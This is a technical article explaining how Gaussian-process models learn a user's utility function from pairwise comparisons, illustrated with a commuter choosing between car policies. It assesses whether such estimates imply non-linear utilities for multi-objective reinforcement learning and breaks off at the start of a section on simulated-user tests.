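# Learning a user's utility function from pairwise comparisons with Gaussian processes, and whether the estimate is non-linear

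## What is being estimated, and the claim about it

A computer system that makes choices for someone has to know what that person wants, and asking is often the easiest way to find out. Preference elicitation is the study of how to ask. In one common form, the system shows a user pairs of options and asks which option in each pair is better. It then fits a utility function to the answers. This function gives each option a number, which is higher the more the user likes the option. One way to fit it is with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, which gives a best guess at the user's utility and a measure of how uncertain that guess is.

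Such estimates are useful in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a software agent learns by trial and error to do a task with several goals. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026) observe in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field takes the user's utility to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of the goals. Malerba and Mannion (2021) argue briefly in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns* that agents should train on non-linear utilities instead, because estimates that come from Gaussian processes and pairwise comparisons will almost certainly be non-linear. Whether that conclusion follows depends on exactly what the system is estimating.

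### A commuter with two objectives

Take a commuter whose self-driving car can favour speed or comfort, a case that Deschamps and colleagues also use. Speed and comfort are her objectives: quantities she cares about, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with more being better. The car follows a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in each situation it meets, possibly with some randomness. One drive to work is one run of the policy. The car collects a little of each objective as it goes, and the totals at the end are the return vector of that run, perhaps (0.8, 0.3) on a clear morning, with speed written first. Traffic varies, so the same policy produces different return vectors on different days. Their average over many days is the policy's value vector. (The formal definitions, which Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning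 and Planning*, also discount rewards that arrive later in a run. A short commute can ignore this.)

Suppose the car has a fast policy with the value vector (0.9, 0.2), a gentle one with (0.3, 0.8) and a timid one with (0.2, 0.7). We can rule out the timid policy because the gentle one beats it on both objectives. The vectors alone don't determine whether the fast or the gentle policy is better. These two policies form the Pareto front, the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

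To choose between the two policies, the car needs the commuter's utility function. A linear utility multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results. With a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on comfort, the fast policy has a utility of 0.69 and the gentle one 0.45. If the weights are swapped, the figures become 0.41 and 0.65, so the gentle policy has the higher utility.

Under a linear utility, the rate of exchange between the objectives never changes. With weights of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on comfort, the commuter would always give up 0.3 of speed for 0.7 of comfort, whether the ride is already smooth or rough. If her utility is instead speed times comfort, the rate depends on how much of each she already has, and no fixed pair of weights can reproduce that. For small exchanges, she would give up 4.5 units of speed per unit of comfort at the fast policy's speed of 0.9 and comfort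 of 0.2, but less than 0.4 at the gentle policy's speed of 0.3 and comfort of 0.8.

A linear utility is sometimes exactly right. Hayes and colleagues give the case where every objective is an amount of some good that the user buys or sells on an open market, so the prices serve as the weights. But they expect a wind farm operator, who weighs power output against turbine wear, to have non-linear preferences. Deschamps and colleagues expect the same of a commuter, who may want to be sure of a comfortable ride before she cares about a faster one.

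In an extreme version of that last preference, she would rank any gain in comfort, however tiny, above any gain in speed. Her preferences would then follow a lexicographic order, and Rodriguez-Soto (2026) points out in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that no utility function can represent such an order. Assuming that she has a utility function therefore already rules out some preferences, even without any assumption about the function's shape.

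### Why users compare and do not score

The commuter cannot write down her utility function, but she could score individual options ("that one is a 0.4") or say which of two she prefers. Malerba and Mannion take their example of an elicitation method from *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018), which uses comparisons. Drawing on earlier studies, Zintgraf and colleagues argue that numbers are an unnatural way to express liking, that a person's scores change with mood, and that comparisons are easier to make and more stable over time.

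More recent evidence gives qualified support to the same conclusion. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories, once by rating them from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. The experts agreed more when they compared. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made many more comparisons than ratings (45,900 against 3,750), but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the team equalised the number of judgments.

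Part of that gain presumably comes from experts using the 1-to-5 scale differently from one another, a problem that a system serving one commuter does not have. For a single user, the argument that scores drift matters more.

Comparisons also have the drawback of being only relative. The commuter who prefers gentle to fast has not revealed whether she likes either. Zhao and colleagues needed some of the ratings to put their rankings on a common scale. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, find that ratings can be cheaper to collect and that a few of them are enough to place an option roughly, while comparisons are better at separating close contenders. They recommend mixing the two to pick the best few from a large pool. Comparisons can still suit the commuter, but the data contain order and very little else, so whatever the fitted function shows beyond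 order has to come from assumptions.

Zintgraf and colleagues make two assumptions about the answers. The first is that the user has a true utility for each option, which she cannot read off directly and which reaches her answer with some error. Write u(A) and u(B) for her true utilities of options A and B. She reports that she prefers A when

u(A) + noise > u(B) + noise,

where each option gets its own random error from a bell curve centred on zero. If A is far better than B she will almost always say so. If they are close, her answer is nearly a coin toss, and she may contradict herself when the same pair comes round again.

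The other assumption is that more of an objective is never worse, other things being equal, which means the utility function is monotonically increasing. Such a function can be linear, like any weighted sum with positive weights, or non-linear, like speed times comfort.

### Averaging before or after

There is an ambiguity in the phrase "the utility of a policy". A policy produces many return vectors, one for each day, and the utility function accepts one vector at a time. One can average the vectors and then apply the utility function, or apply the function to each day and then average the results. The field calls the first criterion scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR). If G is the return vector of a run and E stands for the average over runs, then

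SER = u(E[G])  and  ESR = E[u(G)].

Suppose the commuter's utility is speed times comfort, and the car tosses a coin each morning. On heads it drives as fast as it can, and the day scores (1, 0). On tails it drives as softly as it can, and the day scores (0, 1). This is a mixture policy, which picks among several policies at random at the start of each run. Its value vector is (0.5, 0.5), so its utility under SER is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under ESR its utility is 0, because each day's utility is either 1 × 0 or 0 × 1.

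The gap can reverse a choice. Suppose another policy delivers (0.4, 0.4) every day. Its utility is 0.16 under either criterion, so SER favours the coin toss and ESR favours the steady policy, although the commuter and her utility function are the same in both cases. The steady policy is not on the Pareto front of value vectors, since (0.5, 0.5) is higher on both objectives. A system that discarded dominated value vectors before asking the commuter anything would therefore discard the policy she prefers under ESR.

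None of this can happen with a linear utility. If speed has weight a and comfort has weight b, the average vector (0.5, 0.5) has utility 0.5a + 0.5b. Half the days have utility a and half have utility b, so the average utility is also 0.5a + 0.5b. The same holds for any policy and any number of objectives, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) work through a similar problem in *AETDICE*, with a utility equal to the sum of the logarithms of the objectives. A policy that splits its choices evenly between two extreme actions scores log 25 under SER and log 9 under ESR, while a third action scores log 16 under both. The even split is therefore best under SER, and the third action is best under ESR. With a linear utility, the weights determine which extreme action is best, and the third action is never best.

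Which criterion suits a commuter depends on her circumstances. Rodriguez-Soto uses a commuter to illustrate SER, reasoning that she cares about her average travel time over months or years. Deschamps and colleagues use a commuter to illustrate ESR: a car that is fast for half the year and comfortable for the other half has good averages, but it never gives an acceptable day to someone who wants a minimum of both. In Hayes and colleagues' example, the choice depends on the employer. SER is appropriate if the office is relaxed about starting times, because early days make up for late ones. ESR is appropriate if she is fined for each late arrival, because every drive then has to get her there on time.

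In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the right place to apply the utility function depends on how long the user takes to feel the effects, and that one problem can involve several timescales. They also describe a criterion that applies the function at every step within a run, which would fit a commuter who minds each hard jolt as it happens. For linear utilities, this criterion also leads to the same best policy as the others.

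### The claim of 2021

Malerba and Mannion work with tunable agents, which train on many utility functions and accept a new one when deployed, so that a single agent can serve users with different tastes. In their introduction, they say that estimating a real user's utility function is beyond the scope of their paper and cite Zintgraf and colleagues for an approach that uses Gaussian processes and pairwise comparisons. They state that such techniques are "almost certain to yield non-linear estimates" of what the user wants, and conclude that "agents should therefore be trained to tackle such utilities".

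The paper neither proves nor tests the premise that the estimate is "almost certain" to be non-linear. Its experiments train agents in a small grid world on families of utility functions that the researchers specified, so they never use an estimate from a user's answers. The paper cites Zintgraf and colleagues, who remark that their Gaussian process can model non-linear functions, but this does not show that the estimate is almost certain to be non-linear.

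The same passage gives a separate reason for non-linear utilities. Malerba and Mannion write that non-linear functions can in general approximate the user's utility better, and may be easier for her to understand, because a limit of zero car crashes means more to most people than a weight of −1.5 on each crash. The point about approximation is true in a weak sense. The wider class of functions includes the linear ones, so the best function in it fits at least as well as the best linear one. How much better it fits depends on the user.

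The two papers also apply the utility function to different things. Zintgraf and colleagues define utility on a policy's value vector, as SER does, so the commuter compares averages over many drives. Malerba and Mannion train their agents under ESR, where the function applies to single runs. A function that correctly describes how she ranks averages may not describe how she feels about particular days. This difference matters only if her utility is non-linear, as Malerba and Mannion claim.

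The argument covers three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the *estimate* is non-linear, which depends on the fitting method and the user's answers. A flexible method fitted to a few noisy answers might produce a curve even if the true function is linear. The second is whether the *user's own utility* is non-linear. That is a fact about the user, and a curve in the estimate is at best evidence for it. The third is whether non-linearity in either one makes it necessary to *train* an agent on non-linear utilities.

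The commuter example shows why the practical question has to be answered separately. If her utility is speed times comfort, the gentle policy gets 0.24 and the fast one 0.18. Every linear utility that puts more than half of the weight on comfort also picks the gentle policy. So although her preferences are non-linear, a linear approximation with that weighting leads to the same choice between these two policies. The estimate may also play no part in training. In the procedure of Zintgraf and colleagues, a planner or learner first produces the candidate policies, and the estimated utility only helps the user choose among them. The estimate would matter for training if the agent had to learn a policy for this particular user, or if the candidates did not include the policy she would like best.

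## From answers to an estimated utility: the Gaussian process model

To fit a utility function to comparisons, a system needs a model of the errors people make when they compare, and a prior view of which utility functions are plausible. Zintgraf and colleagues use an error model that dates back to Louis Thurstone in 1927, which adds a bell-curve error to each option's true value. According to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026), economists later made the true value a weighted sum of an option's features, and chose the weights that made people's observed choices most probable. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2005), Chu and Ghahramani kept Thurstone's errors but replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. Their formula for the probability of each answer is still in use, for example in *Knowledge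 Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026). The tutorial sets out nine models that combine Gaussian processes with different assumptions about how people compare and choose.

### A probability distribution over utility functions

Under a Gaussian process (GP), the utilities of any finite list of options, such as the commuter's fast, gentle and timid policies, have a joint Gaussian distribution. Each utility follows a bell curve, and any two may be correlated. Two functions, the prior mean and the kernel, determine this distribution. The prior mean gives the expected utility of each option before the user has given any answers. Preference models usually set it to zero everywhere, which loses little because any other constant would cancel out of every comparison. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the utilities of options x and x′.

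A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = v exp(−Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / (2ℓᵢ²)),

where xᵢ is the option's score on objective i and v is the prior variance of each utility. The length scale ℓᵢ controls how far apart two options must be on objective i before their utilities become nearly unrelated.

Suppose that v is 1, that both length scales are 0.5, and that we somehow learned that the gentle policy, at (0.3, 0.8), has a utility of exactly 1. Before that, every policy had an expected utility of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The timid policy at (0.2, 0.7) is close to the gentle one, so its expected utility rises to 0.96 and its standard deviation falls to 0.28. The fast policy at (0.9, 0.2) is much further away, so its expected utility rises only to 0.24 and its standard deviation falls only to 0.97. If c is the kernel value between the gentle policy and another policy,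 the other policy's utility now has mean c and variance 1 − c². With length scales of 2, c would be 0.91 for the fast policy, and we would also learn a good deal about its utility from the gentle policy's.

These figures leave a 44% chance that the timid policy has higher utility than the gentle one, although it is worse on both objectives. The squared exponential kernel depends only on distance, so the prior does not include the assumption that more is better.

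The linear kernel is

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ vᵢ xᵢ xᵢ′.

This covariance results if the utility is a weighted sum, u(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, and each weight wᵢ is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance vᵢ. Every function this prior can produce is a weighted sum, so if the gentle policy has a utility of 1, an option with half as much of both objectives, at (0.15, 0.4), must have a utility of 0.5.

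A GP can therefore be linear or non-linear, depending on the kernel the designer chooses before the user answers any questions. Chu and Ghahramani used the non-linear squared exponential kernel on five benchmark datasets and the linear kernel to rank medical documents by their relevance to a query.

### The chance of an answer

Write eₐ and e_b for the independent errors on options a and b, each with standard deviation s. The commuter reports that she prefers a when u(a) + eₐ > u(b) + e_b, which we can rearrange as e_b − eₐ < u(a) − u(b). The difference between the two errors is also Gaussian. Its variance is s² + s² = 2s², so its standard deviation is s√2. The chance that it falls below the utility gap is

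P(a preferred to b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of z. Statisticians call this a probit likelihood. If s√2 is 1, the chance that she chooses a is 50% when the gap is 0, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2.

Chu and Ghahramani multiply these probabilities to get the probability of a whole set of answers. This assumes that the errors are independent across questions, even when the same option comes up again. That seems reasonable for someone whose judgement wavers from one question to the next, but it is wrong if the error comes from a mistaken view of an option. For example, if the commuter tried the fast policy only once, on a day with unusually light traffic, all her comparisons involving it share the same error.

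Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated this problem with a woman who compares room temperatures. They gave each of 16 temperatures one fixed error and generated 80 comparisons. The model that assumes fresh errors fitted the fixed errors as if they were part of her utility function and understated the uncertainty. A model with one error per option did better. So some bumps in a fitted utility can come from mistakes that repeat, and asking more questions about the same options will not remove them.

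Both models assume that a single utility function underlies the answers. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (2022) drops that assumption and allows for a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Benavoli and Azzimonti think that modelling the cause of an apparent inconsistency, such as noise or several competing utilities, is more insightful and more accurate than treating the person as simply irrational. A single utility function is also practical for a system that must eventually pick one policy, because it always ranks the candidates.

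### Combining the prior with the answers

Let u be the list of utilities of the options that have appeared in questions, and K the matrix of kernel values between them. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the chance of the answers:

p(u | answers) ∝ exp(−½ uᵀK⁻¹u) × Πₖ Φ(zₖ).

Here zₖ is the utility gap in answer k (preferred option minus rejected option) divided by s√2.

Φ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 1, so an answer makes a large utility gap that contradicts it very unlikely, but hardly distinguishes a large gap that agrees with it from a very large one. The posterior is therefore lopsided, not Gaussian. If the user had given numerical scores with Gaussian errors, each factor would be the exponential of a quadratic, and the posterior would be Gaussian, with exact formulas for its mean and covariance.

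Chu and Ghahramani deal with this through the Laplace approximation, which substitutes a Gaussian that matches the posterior around its peak. They find the peak by minimising

S(u) = −Σₖ ln Φ(zₖ) + ½ uᵀK⁻¹u.

The first term is large when the utilities make the user's answers improbable, and the second is large when the utilities are improbable under the prior. Chu and Ghahramani prove that S is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a standard search such as Newton's method can find the minimum without stopping at a higher local minimum.

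The next step is to measure how sharply S curves at the minimum. The matrix of second derivatives of S there is K⁻¹ + Λ, where Λ is the part due to the answers. The inverse of this matrix is the covariance of the approximating Gaussian, so the uncertainty is smaller when S curves more sharply.

The kernel also lets the model estimate the utility of options that the user has never compared. If û is the list of utilities at the peak and k(x) is the list of kernel values between a new option x and the compared ones, the expected utility of x is k(x)ᵀK⁻¹û. If two new options a and b have expected utilities μₐ and μ_b, and the difference between their utilities has variance V, the predicted chance that the user prefers a is Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(2s² + V)).

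### One answer by hand

Suppose the commuter has answered one question and prefers the gentle policy to the fast one. Let d be the gentle policy's utility minus the fast one's. The prior variance of d is the sum of the two utilities' prior variances minus twice their prior covariance. We can scale the kernel to make this variance 1, and choose s so that the standard deviation of the noise on d, s√2, is also 1.

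The posterior density of d is then proportional to φ(d)Φ(d), where φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d. Apart from a constant, its logarithm is −d²/2 + ln Φ(d). The peak is where the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

d = φ(d)/Φ(d).

The right-hand side is 0.509 at d = 0.50 and 0.504 at d = 0.51. The two sides are equal at d ≈ 0.506, the most probable gap.

The variance depends on the curvature at that point. The prior contributes 1 to the curvature, and the answer contributes r(d + r), where r is φ(d)/Φ(d). Since r equals d at the peak, the answer's contribution is 2d², or about 0.51. The total is 1.51, so the approximate posterior variance is 1/1.51, or about 0.66. The predicted chance that she would give the same answer next time is therefore Φ(0.506 / √(1 + 0.66)), or about 0.65.

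In this case the chance that she repeats her answer is exactly 2/3. She gave the first answer because d was greater than −e₁, where e₁ was the error on the gap. She will repeat it if d is also greater than −e₂, where e₂ is a new error. Before any answers, d, −e₁ and −e₂ are three independent draws from the same bell curve, so d is the largest of the three with probability 1/3 and larger than −e₁ with probability 1/2. The chance of the second answer given the first is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. By the same reasoning, five identical answers in a row would raise the chance of a sixth to 6/7.

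The chance that she really prefers the gentle policy is a little higher, at 3/4, because even a person with a clear preference sometimes gives the wrong answer. Either way, one comparison moves the estimate only modestly from 1/2.

### Skew Gaussian processes and other methods

The exact posterior for d in this example is a skew-normal distribution, an asymmetric bell curve. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, prove more generally that a GP prior with the probit likelihood gives a posterior that is a skew Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that allows for this asymmetry. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) extends the approach to data of several types, which would suit a system that collects some ratings as well as comparisons.

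The posterior has an exact formula, but its normalising constant is hard to compute because it is an integral with as many dimensions as there are answers. Benavoli and colleagues therefore draw samples from the posterior instead. Each sample is the sum of a Gaussian draw and a second term computed from a draw from a truncated Gaussian, one cut off below a threshold. The simplest way to sample a truncated Gaussian is to draw from the full one and discard whatever falls outside the allowed region, but the number of discarded draws grows exponentially with the number of answers. Their algorithm, linear elliptical slice sampling, avoids this by calculating in advance which points are acceptable.

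Other methods also approximate the posterior with a Gaussian but fit it differently. Expectation propagation aims to match the posterior's mean and variance, whereas the Laplace approximation matches its peak and the curvature there. *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) reports that expectation propagation usually covers the posterior better. Variational inference searches for the Gaussian that diverges least from the posterior. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, use variational inference for people who judge by several hidden utilities at once. The Laplace approximation fails in this case because the utilities can be swapped without changing any prediction.

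For the commuter's single answer, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Centre of the gap | Variance of the gap | Chance that she prefers gentle | Chance of the same answer again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.506 (peak) | 0.66 | 0.733 | 0.653 |
| Matching mean and variance | 0.564 (mean) | 0.68 | 0.753 | 0.668 |
| Exact | 0.564 (mean) | 0.68 | 0.750 | 0.667 |

These differences wouldn't change anyone's choice of policy, but the error can be larger with more answers. In a one-dimensional example with seven comparisons, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga found that the Laplace approximation put the utility far too low at a point near the true maximum. They also searched for the best option on six test functions, with 20 repetitions of each and a limit of 100 comparisons. The exact posterior led to better options than the Laplace approximation on all six and took less computing time.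 The answers in these tests came from mathematical functions, so the results show that the approximation can lead a search to a worse option, but they don't measure how much this would affect a human user.

The Laplace approximation is still used, however. *DT-PBO* (2025) replaces the GP with a decision tree that is easier to interpret, but it keeps the Laplace approximation and leaves other approximations for future research.

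### Where the settings come from

The length scales, the kernel variance and the noise level all affect the estimate, and the user supplies none of them directly. The usual approach is to choose the settings with the highest evidence, which is the probability of the user's answers averaged over all the utility functions in the prior. Chu and Ghahramani compute the evidence from the Laplace approximation and use its gradient to improve the settings. They recommend starting from several different points and keeping the result with the highest evidence. A fuller Bayesian treatment would average over many settings, but would take much more computation.

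The answers depend only on the ratio of utility to noise. If we multiplied every utility and every error by ten, the commuter would give the same answers. Benavoli and colleagues therefore fix the noise variance at ½ for each option and estimate only the kernel variance. The noise on the gap then has variance 1, as in the calculation above. If a user never made errors, their answers would not determine the scale of the utility.

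With few answers, the evidence is a poor guide to the model's settings, so they have to come from somewhere other than the commuter's answers. Before the first question, a prior with mean zero gives each answer a probability of ½ whatever the length scale, noise level or type of kernel, so one answer provides no information about any of them. Two answers can be misleading. If the commuter gives the same answer twice to the same question, the evidence is highest when the noise is zero, and a system that chose the settings that maximize it would conclude that she never makes mistakes.

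One source is other people's answers. In *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation* (2010), Bonilla, Guo and Sanner fit one GP to many users at once. The covariance between two utilities is the product of a kernel on the items and a kernel on the users, so one person's answer affects the estimate for another in proportion to how similar they are. The commuter's estimate would therefore also use answers from people with similar characteristics who had already compared similar policies.

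They tested the method on 5,000 Japanese users' rankings of ten types of sushi. In each round, they learned the settings from a sample of 50 earlier users and held them fixed while questioning new ones. Even after a few questions, the recommendations were closer to each new user's favourite than those of two rival methods. That comparison somewhat favours the GP, because at least one of the rivals made no use of other people's answers. In a more telling test of the GP method alone, the learned settings gave significantly better recommendations than default ones. The drawback of learning the settings from other people is that the shape of a new user's estimated utility, including how curved it is, depends partly on what those people like.

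### How the cost grows

The Laplace approximation needs a matrix with one row for each distinct option, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of options, so doubling the options takes about eight times as long. The number of comparisons affects the time much less, which helps because 20 options can produce 190 different pairs. Chu and Ghahramani confirmed this with the medical documents by comparing their method with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that treats each pair as a separate example. The classifier's running time grew roughly as the number of pairs to the power of 2.2, while the GP's hardly changed.

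The exact sampler works with a matrix that has one row per answer, so its computing time grows with the cube of the number of answers. For one commuter who answers a few dozen questions, either method is fast. Larger problems need sparse approximations, which summarise the data through a smaller set of points and can make computing time grow roughly linearly with the number of answers. Benavoli and Azzimonti use one to model the skills of tennis players from about 4,400 match results.

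### A Gaussian process, a weighted sum or a neural network

The main argument for a GP over a weighted sum is that it can fit a curved utility without the designer having to specify the curve. Benavoli and Azzimonti tested this on 679 choices between air, bus, car and train for journeys between Montreal and Toronto. Their model predicted 84% of the held-out choices with a linear kernel and 90% with a squared exponential kernel. This is good evidence that a linear utility can miss something, but 679 choices are many more than one commuter would make, and they came from different travellers, whose tastes presumably differed. The weighted sum has an advantage when answers are few, because with two objectives its ranking depends only on the ratio of two weights. If the user's utility is close to linear, a system should need fewer questions to find that ratio than to learn a whole surface.

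The argument against using a neural network here is that there are few answers to learn from. A network has many weights to fit, while a GP has only a few settings and falls back on its prior where there are no answers. In another simulated example, Benavoli and Azzimonti trained three models on 130 comparisons of temperature and humidity. Their GP preference model correctly predicted 95% of new answers, and a small neural network predicted 85%. But the network took both options as input and predicted the winner directly, without estimating a utility function. A GP classifier that worked the same way predicted only 86%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from assuming that a single utility function explains all the answers, and a neural network could also make that assumption.

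Another advantage of the GP is that it measures its own uncertainty. In the simulated room temperature example, with error-free answers, it was still unclear after 19 comparisons whether the woman preferred 20 degrees to 18, and the posterior for the difference in utility was spread across both sides of zero. After 40 comparisons, the model gave a probability close to 1 that she preferred 20 degrees, although she had never compared the two. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that an AI assistant learning from a person who sometimes errs will remain under her supervision only if it models its uncertainty about her utility, which rules out standard neural networks that output a single best guess.

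That result does not favour a squared exponential kernel over a linear one, because a Bayesian weighted sum also includes uncertainty, though only about its weights. If the commuter's utility is curved, enough answers will concentrate the linear model's posterior on one set of weights, even though no weights can reproduce the curve.

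## Choosing the questions and using the fact that more is better

The car can mix the fast and gentle policies as well as offer each alone, so there is more than one pair to ask about. Driving fast on half the days and gently on the rest gives a value vector of (0.6, 0.5), and other proportions give other points on the line between the two policies' value vectors. Zintgraf and colleagues allow mixtures like these, so their system may have infinitely many candidates. Even a finite list soon produces too many pairs to go through, since 75 options make 2,775 pairs.

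The system therefore works in a loop. It asks a question, fits the Gaussian process to all the answers so far, and uses the posterior to choose the most useful next question. The loop ends when the user is satisfied or runs out of patience. The rule that scores the possible questions is called an acquisition function. In the pairwise version that Zintgraf and colleagues took from earlier work by Brochu and colleagues, each new question compares the winner of the last comparison with an option picked by the acquisition function.

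### Expected improvement

Zintgraf and colleagues pick the challenger by its expected improvement. If u* is the utility of the best option so far, the expected improvement of a new option x is

EI(x) = E[max(u(x) − u*, 0)],

where the average is over the posterior. An option that turns out worse than the current favourite counts as zero and not as a loss, so an uncertain option can score well even if its expected utility is low.

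In the earlier example, where the gentle policy has a utility of exactly 1, the timid policy has a 44% chance of beating it. The fast policy has only a 22% chance, but its utility is much less certain, so it could win by much more. Its expected improvement is 0.12, compared with 0.09 for the timid policy, so the system asks the commuter to compare gentle with fast.

### Expected utility of the best option

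Expected improvement comes from Bayesian optimisation, a way to search for the best setting of something when each trial is expensive and returns a measured value. A comparison returns only a winner. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, therefore start from what the question is for. When the questions stop, the system will recommend the option with the highest expected utility, so the best last question is the one that is expected to raise this figure most. Calculating that directly is slow, because the system would have to work out a new recommendation for each answer to each possible question. Lin and colleagues prove that, if the user makes no errors, the system can simply choose the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

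EUBO(a, b) = E[max(u(a), u(b))].

Suppose the system asks the commuter about a pair of options, and each answer would lead it to recommend a different option. It would do at least as well to ask about those two recommendations directly, because the commuter would pick the better one. The best pair to ask about is therefore also the best pair to offer to someone who can choose between them.

If the posterior is Gaussian, EUBO has an exact formula. Let μₐ and μ_b be the expected utilities, σ the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities, and α = (μₐ − μ_b)/σ. Then

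EUBO(a, b) = μₐΦ(α) + μ_bΦ(−α) + σφ(α).

If the user makes errors, the chosen question may not be the best one. But Lin and colleagues show that its value is at most 0.43s below that of the best question with error-free answers, where s is the standard deviation of the error on each option.

In the commuter's case, EUBO also selects gentle against fast, which scores 1.12, compared with 1.10 for timid against fast and 1.09 for gentle against timid. When one option is a favourite with a known utility, EUBO equals that utility plus the challenger's expected improvement, so the two rules choose the same challenger.

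They can disagree when the system uses expected improvement to choose both options. The timid and fast policies have a joint expected improvement of 0.20, because either might beat the gentle policy, while gentle and fast have only 0.12. The system would therefore ask the commuter to compare timid with fast, and her answer would not show whether either beats gentle, the one policy already known to be good.

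Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) prove in *qEUBO* that this problem can be permanent. In a case they construct, a system that chooses pairs by expected improvement never closes the gap to the best option, however many questions it asks. With EUBO, the expected gap shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of questions, if the list of options is finite and some technical conditions hold. They also ran each rule for 150 questions on six test problems with simulated, error-prone answers. EUBO did best on five of them, while expected improvement performed about as well at first but later tended to stall.

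EUBO is therefore the better rule for choosing both options in a question when the aim is to find a good option. Expected improvement still suits a system that only needs one option to compare with the current best, or that is deciding what to try next. Lin and colleagues use a version of it to decide which experiment to run, since repeating the best known experiment cannot improve on it.

Other rules choose the question whose answer should reveal the most about the whole utility function. One of these, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, was slightly worse than EUBO at finding good options in Lin and colleagues' simulations. But it may be better for finding out whether the commuter's utility is curved. EUBO collects answers about likely favourites, so the shape of the estimate elsewhere comes mostly from the prior.

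### Building in that more is better

The timid policy's expected improvement should be zero, not 0.09, because the policy is worse than the gentle one on both objectives. *Bayesian preference elicitation for decision support in multi-objective optimization* (Huber, Rojas Gonzalez and Astudillo, 2025) points out that functions drawn from a GP prior are almost surely not monotonic. The system can remove the timid policy from its list, but the fitted function can still slope downwards in places, which distorts its estimates for the remaining options.

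Zintgraf and colleagues' first remedy is a linear prior mean. Before any answers, the expected utility is an equally weighted sum instead of zero, so the gentle and fast policies both start at 0.55 and the timid policy at 0.45. The kernel still allows curved functions. With the kernel from the example, the linear mean lowers the prior chance that timid beats gentle from 50% to 36%. It also assumes, without evidence, that the commuter cares equally about speed and comfort.

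Their other remedy is to add virtual comparisons, which are answers the user never gave but surely would give. Whenever the system selects an option, it records that the option beats the nadir point, which has the lowest value of every objective, and loses to the ideal point, which has the highest. For the commuter, these points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Unlike the linear mean, these comparisons require no assumptions about the weights.

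Huber and colleagues instead draw random pairs in which one point beats the other on every objective. Pairs of distant points provide the most information. Suppose we add the virtual answer that gentle beats timid and model it as an ordinary answer, with a noise standard deviation of 1 on the gap between their utilities. The probability that gentle is better then rises only from 50% to 59%. Under the prior, the two utilities are likely to be nearly equal, so noise could easily have produced this answer.

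A stricter method constrains the slope of the function. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) combines the GP preference model with a technique by Riihimäki and Vehtari. The slope of a GP is also a GP, so the model can include slopes at chosen points alongside the utilities. Each of these points contributes a factor of Φ(slope/ν) to the posterior. With ν set to one millionth, the factor is almost exactly 1 for a positive slope and 0 for a negative one.

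The constraint applies only at the chosen points. *Fast Gaussian Processes under Monotonicity Constraints* (2025) explains that the function is likely to be approximately monotonic elsewhere if there are many points and they are well spread. According to *Automatic monotonicity detection for Gaussian Processes* (2016), fairly few points are enough, which helps because computing time grows with the cube of the number of points and data combined. Grids quickly become impractical because five levels per objective make 25 points with two objectives and 3,125 with five.

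Another option is to replace the GP with neural networks. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) uses eight small networks whose weights are all positive, so the estimate can never slope downwards. Disagreement between the networks serves as a measure of uncertainty. On six test problems with simulated users, this model led to better options than a GP without monotonicity information. Without the positive-weight constraint, the networks did worse but still better than the GP, so monotonicity explains only part of the gain. A linear model did slightly better than the networks when the simulated user's utility was linear, and worse on the other problems.

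### Tests on simulated users

Zintgraf and colleagues tested their two remedies on simulated users with five objectives. Each user's utility was a weighted sum of one curve per objective. Some curves were stacked sigmoids, which are S-shaped steps that rise quickly around a threshold. The others were cubics, which are nearly flat around one point and steeper on either side. The team drew the curves and the sets of candidate policies at random, added a small error to the answers, and averaged the results over 100 runs of each setting.

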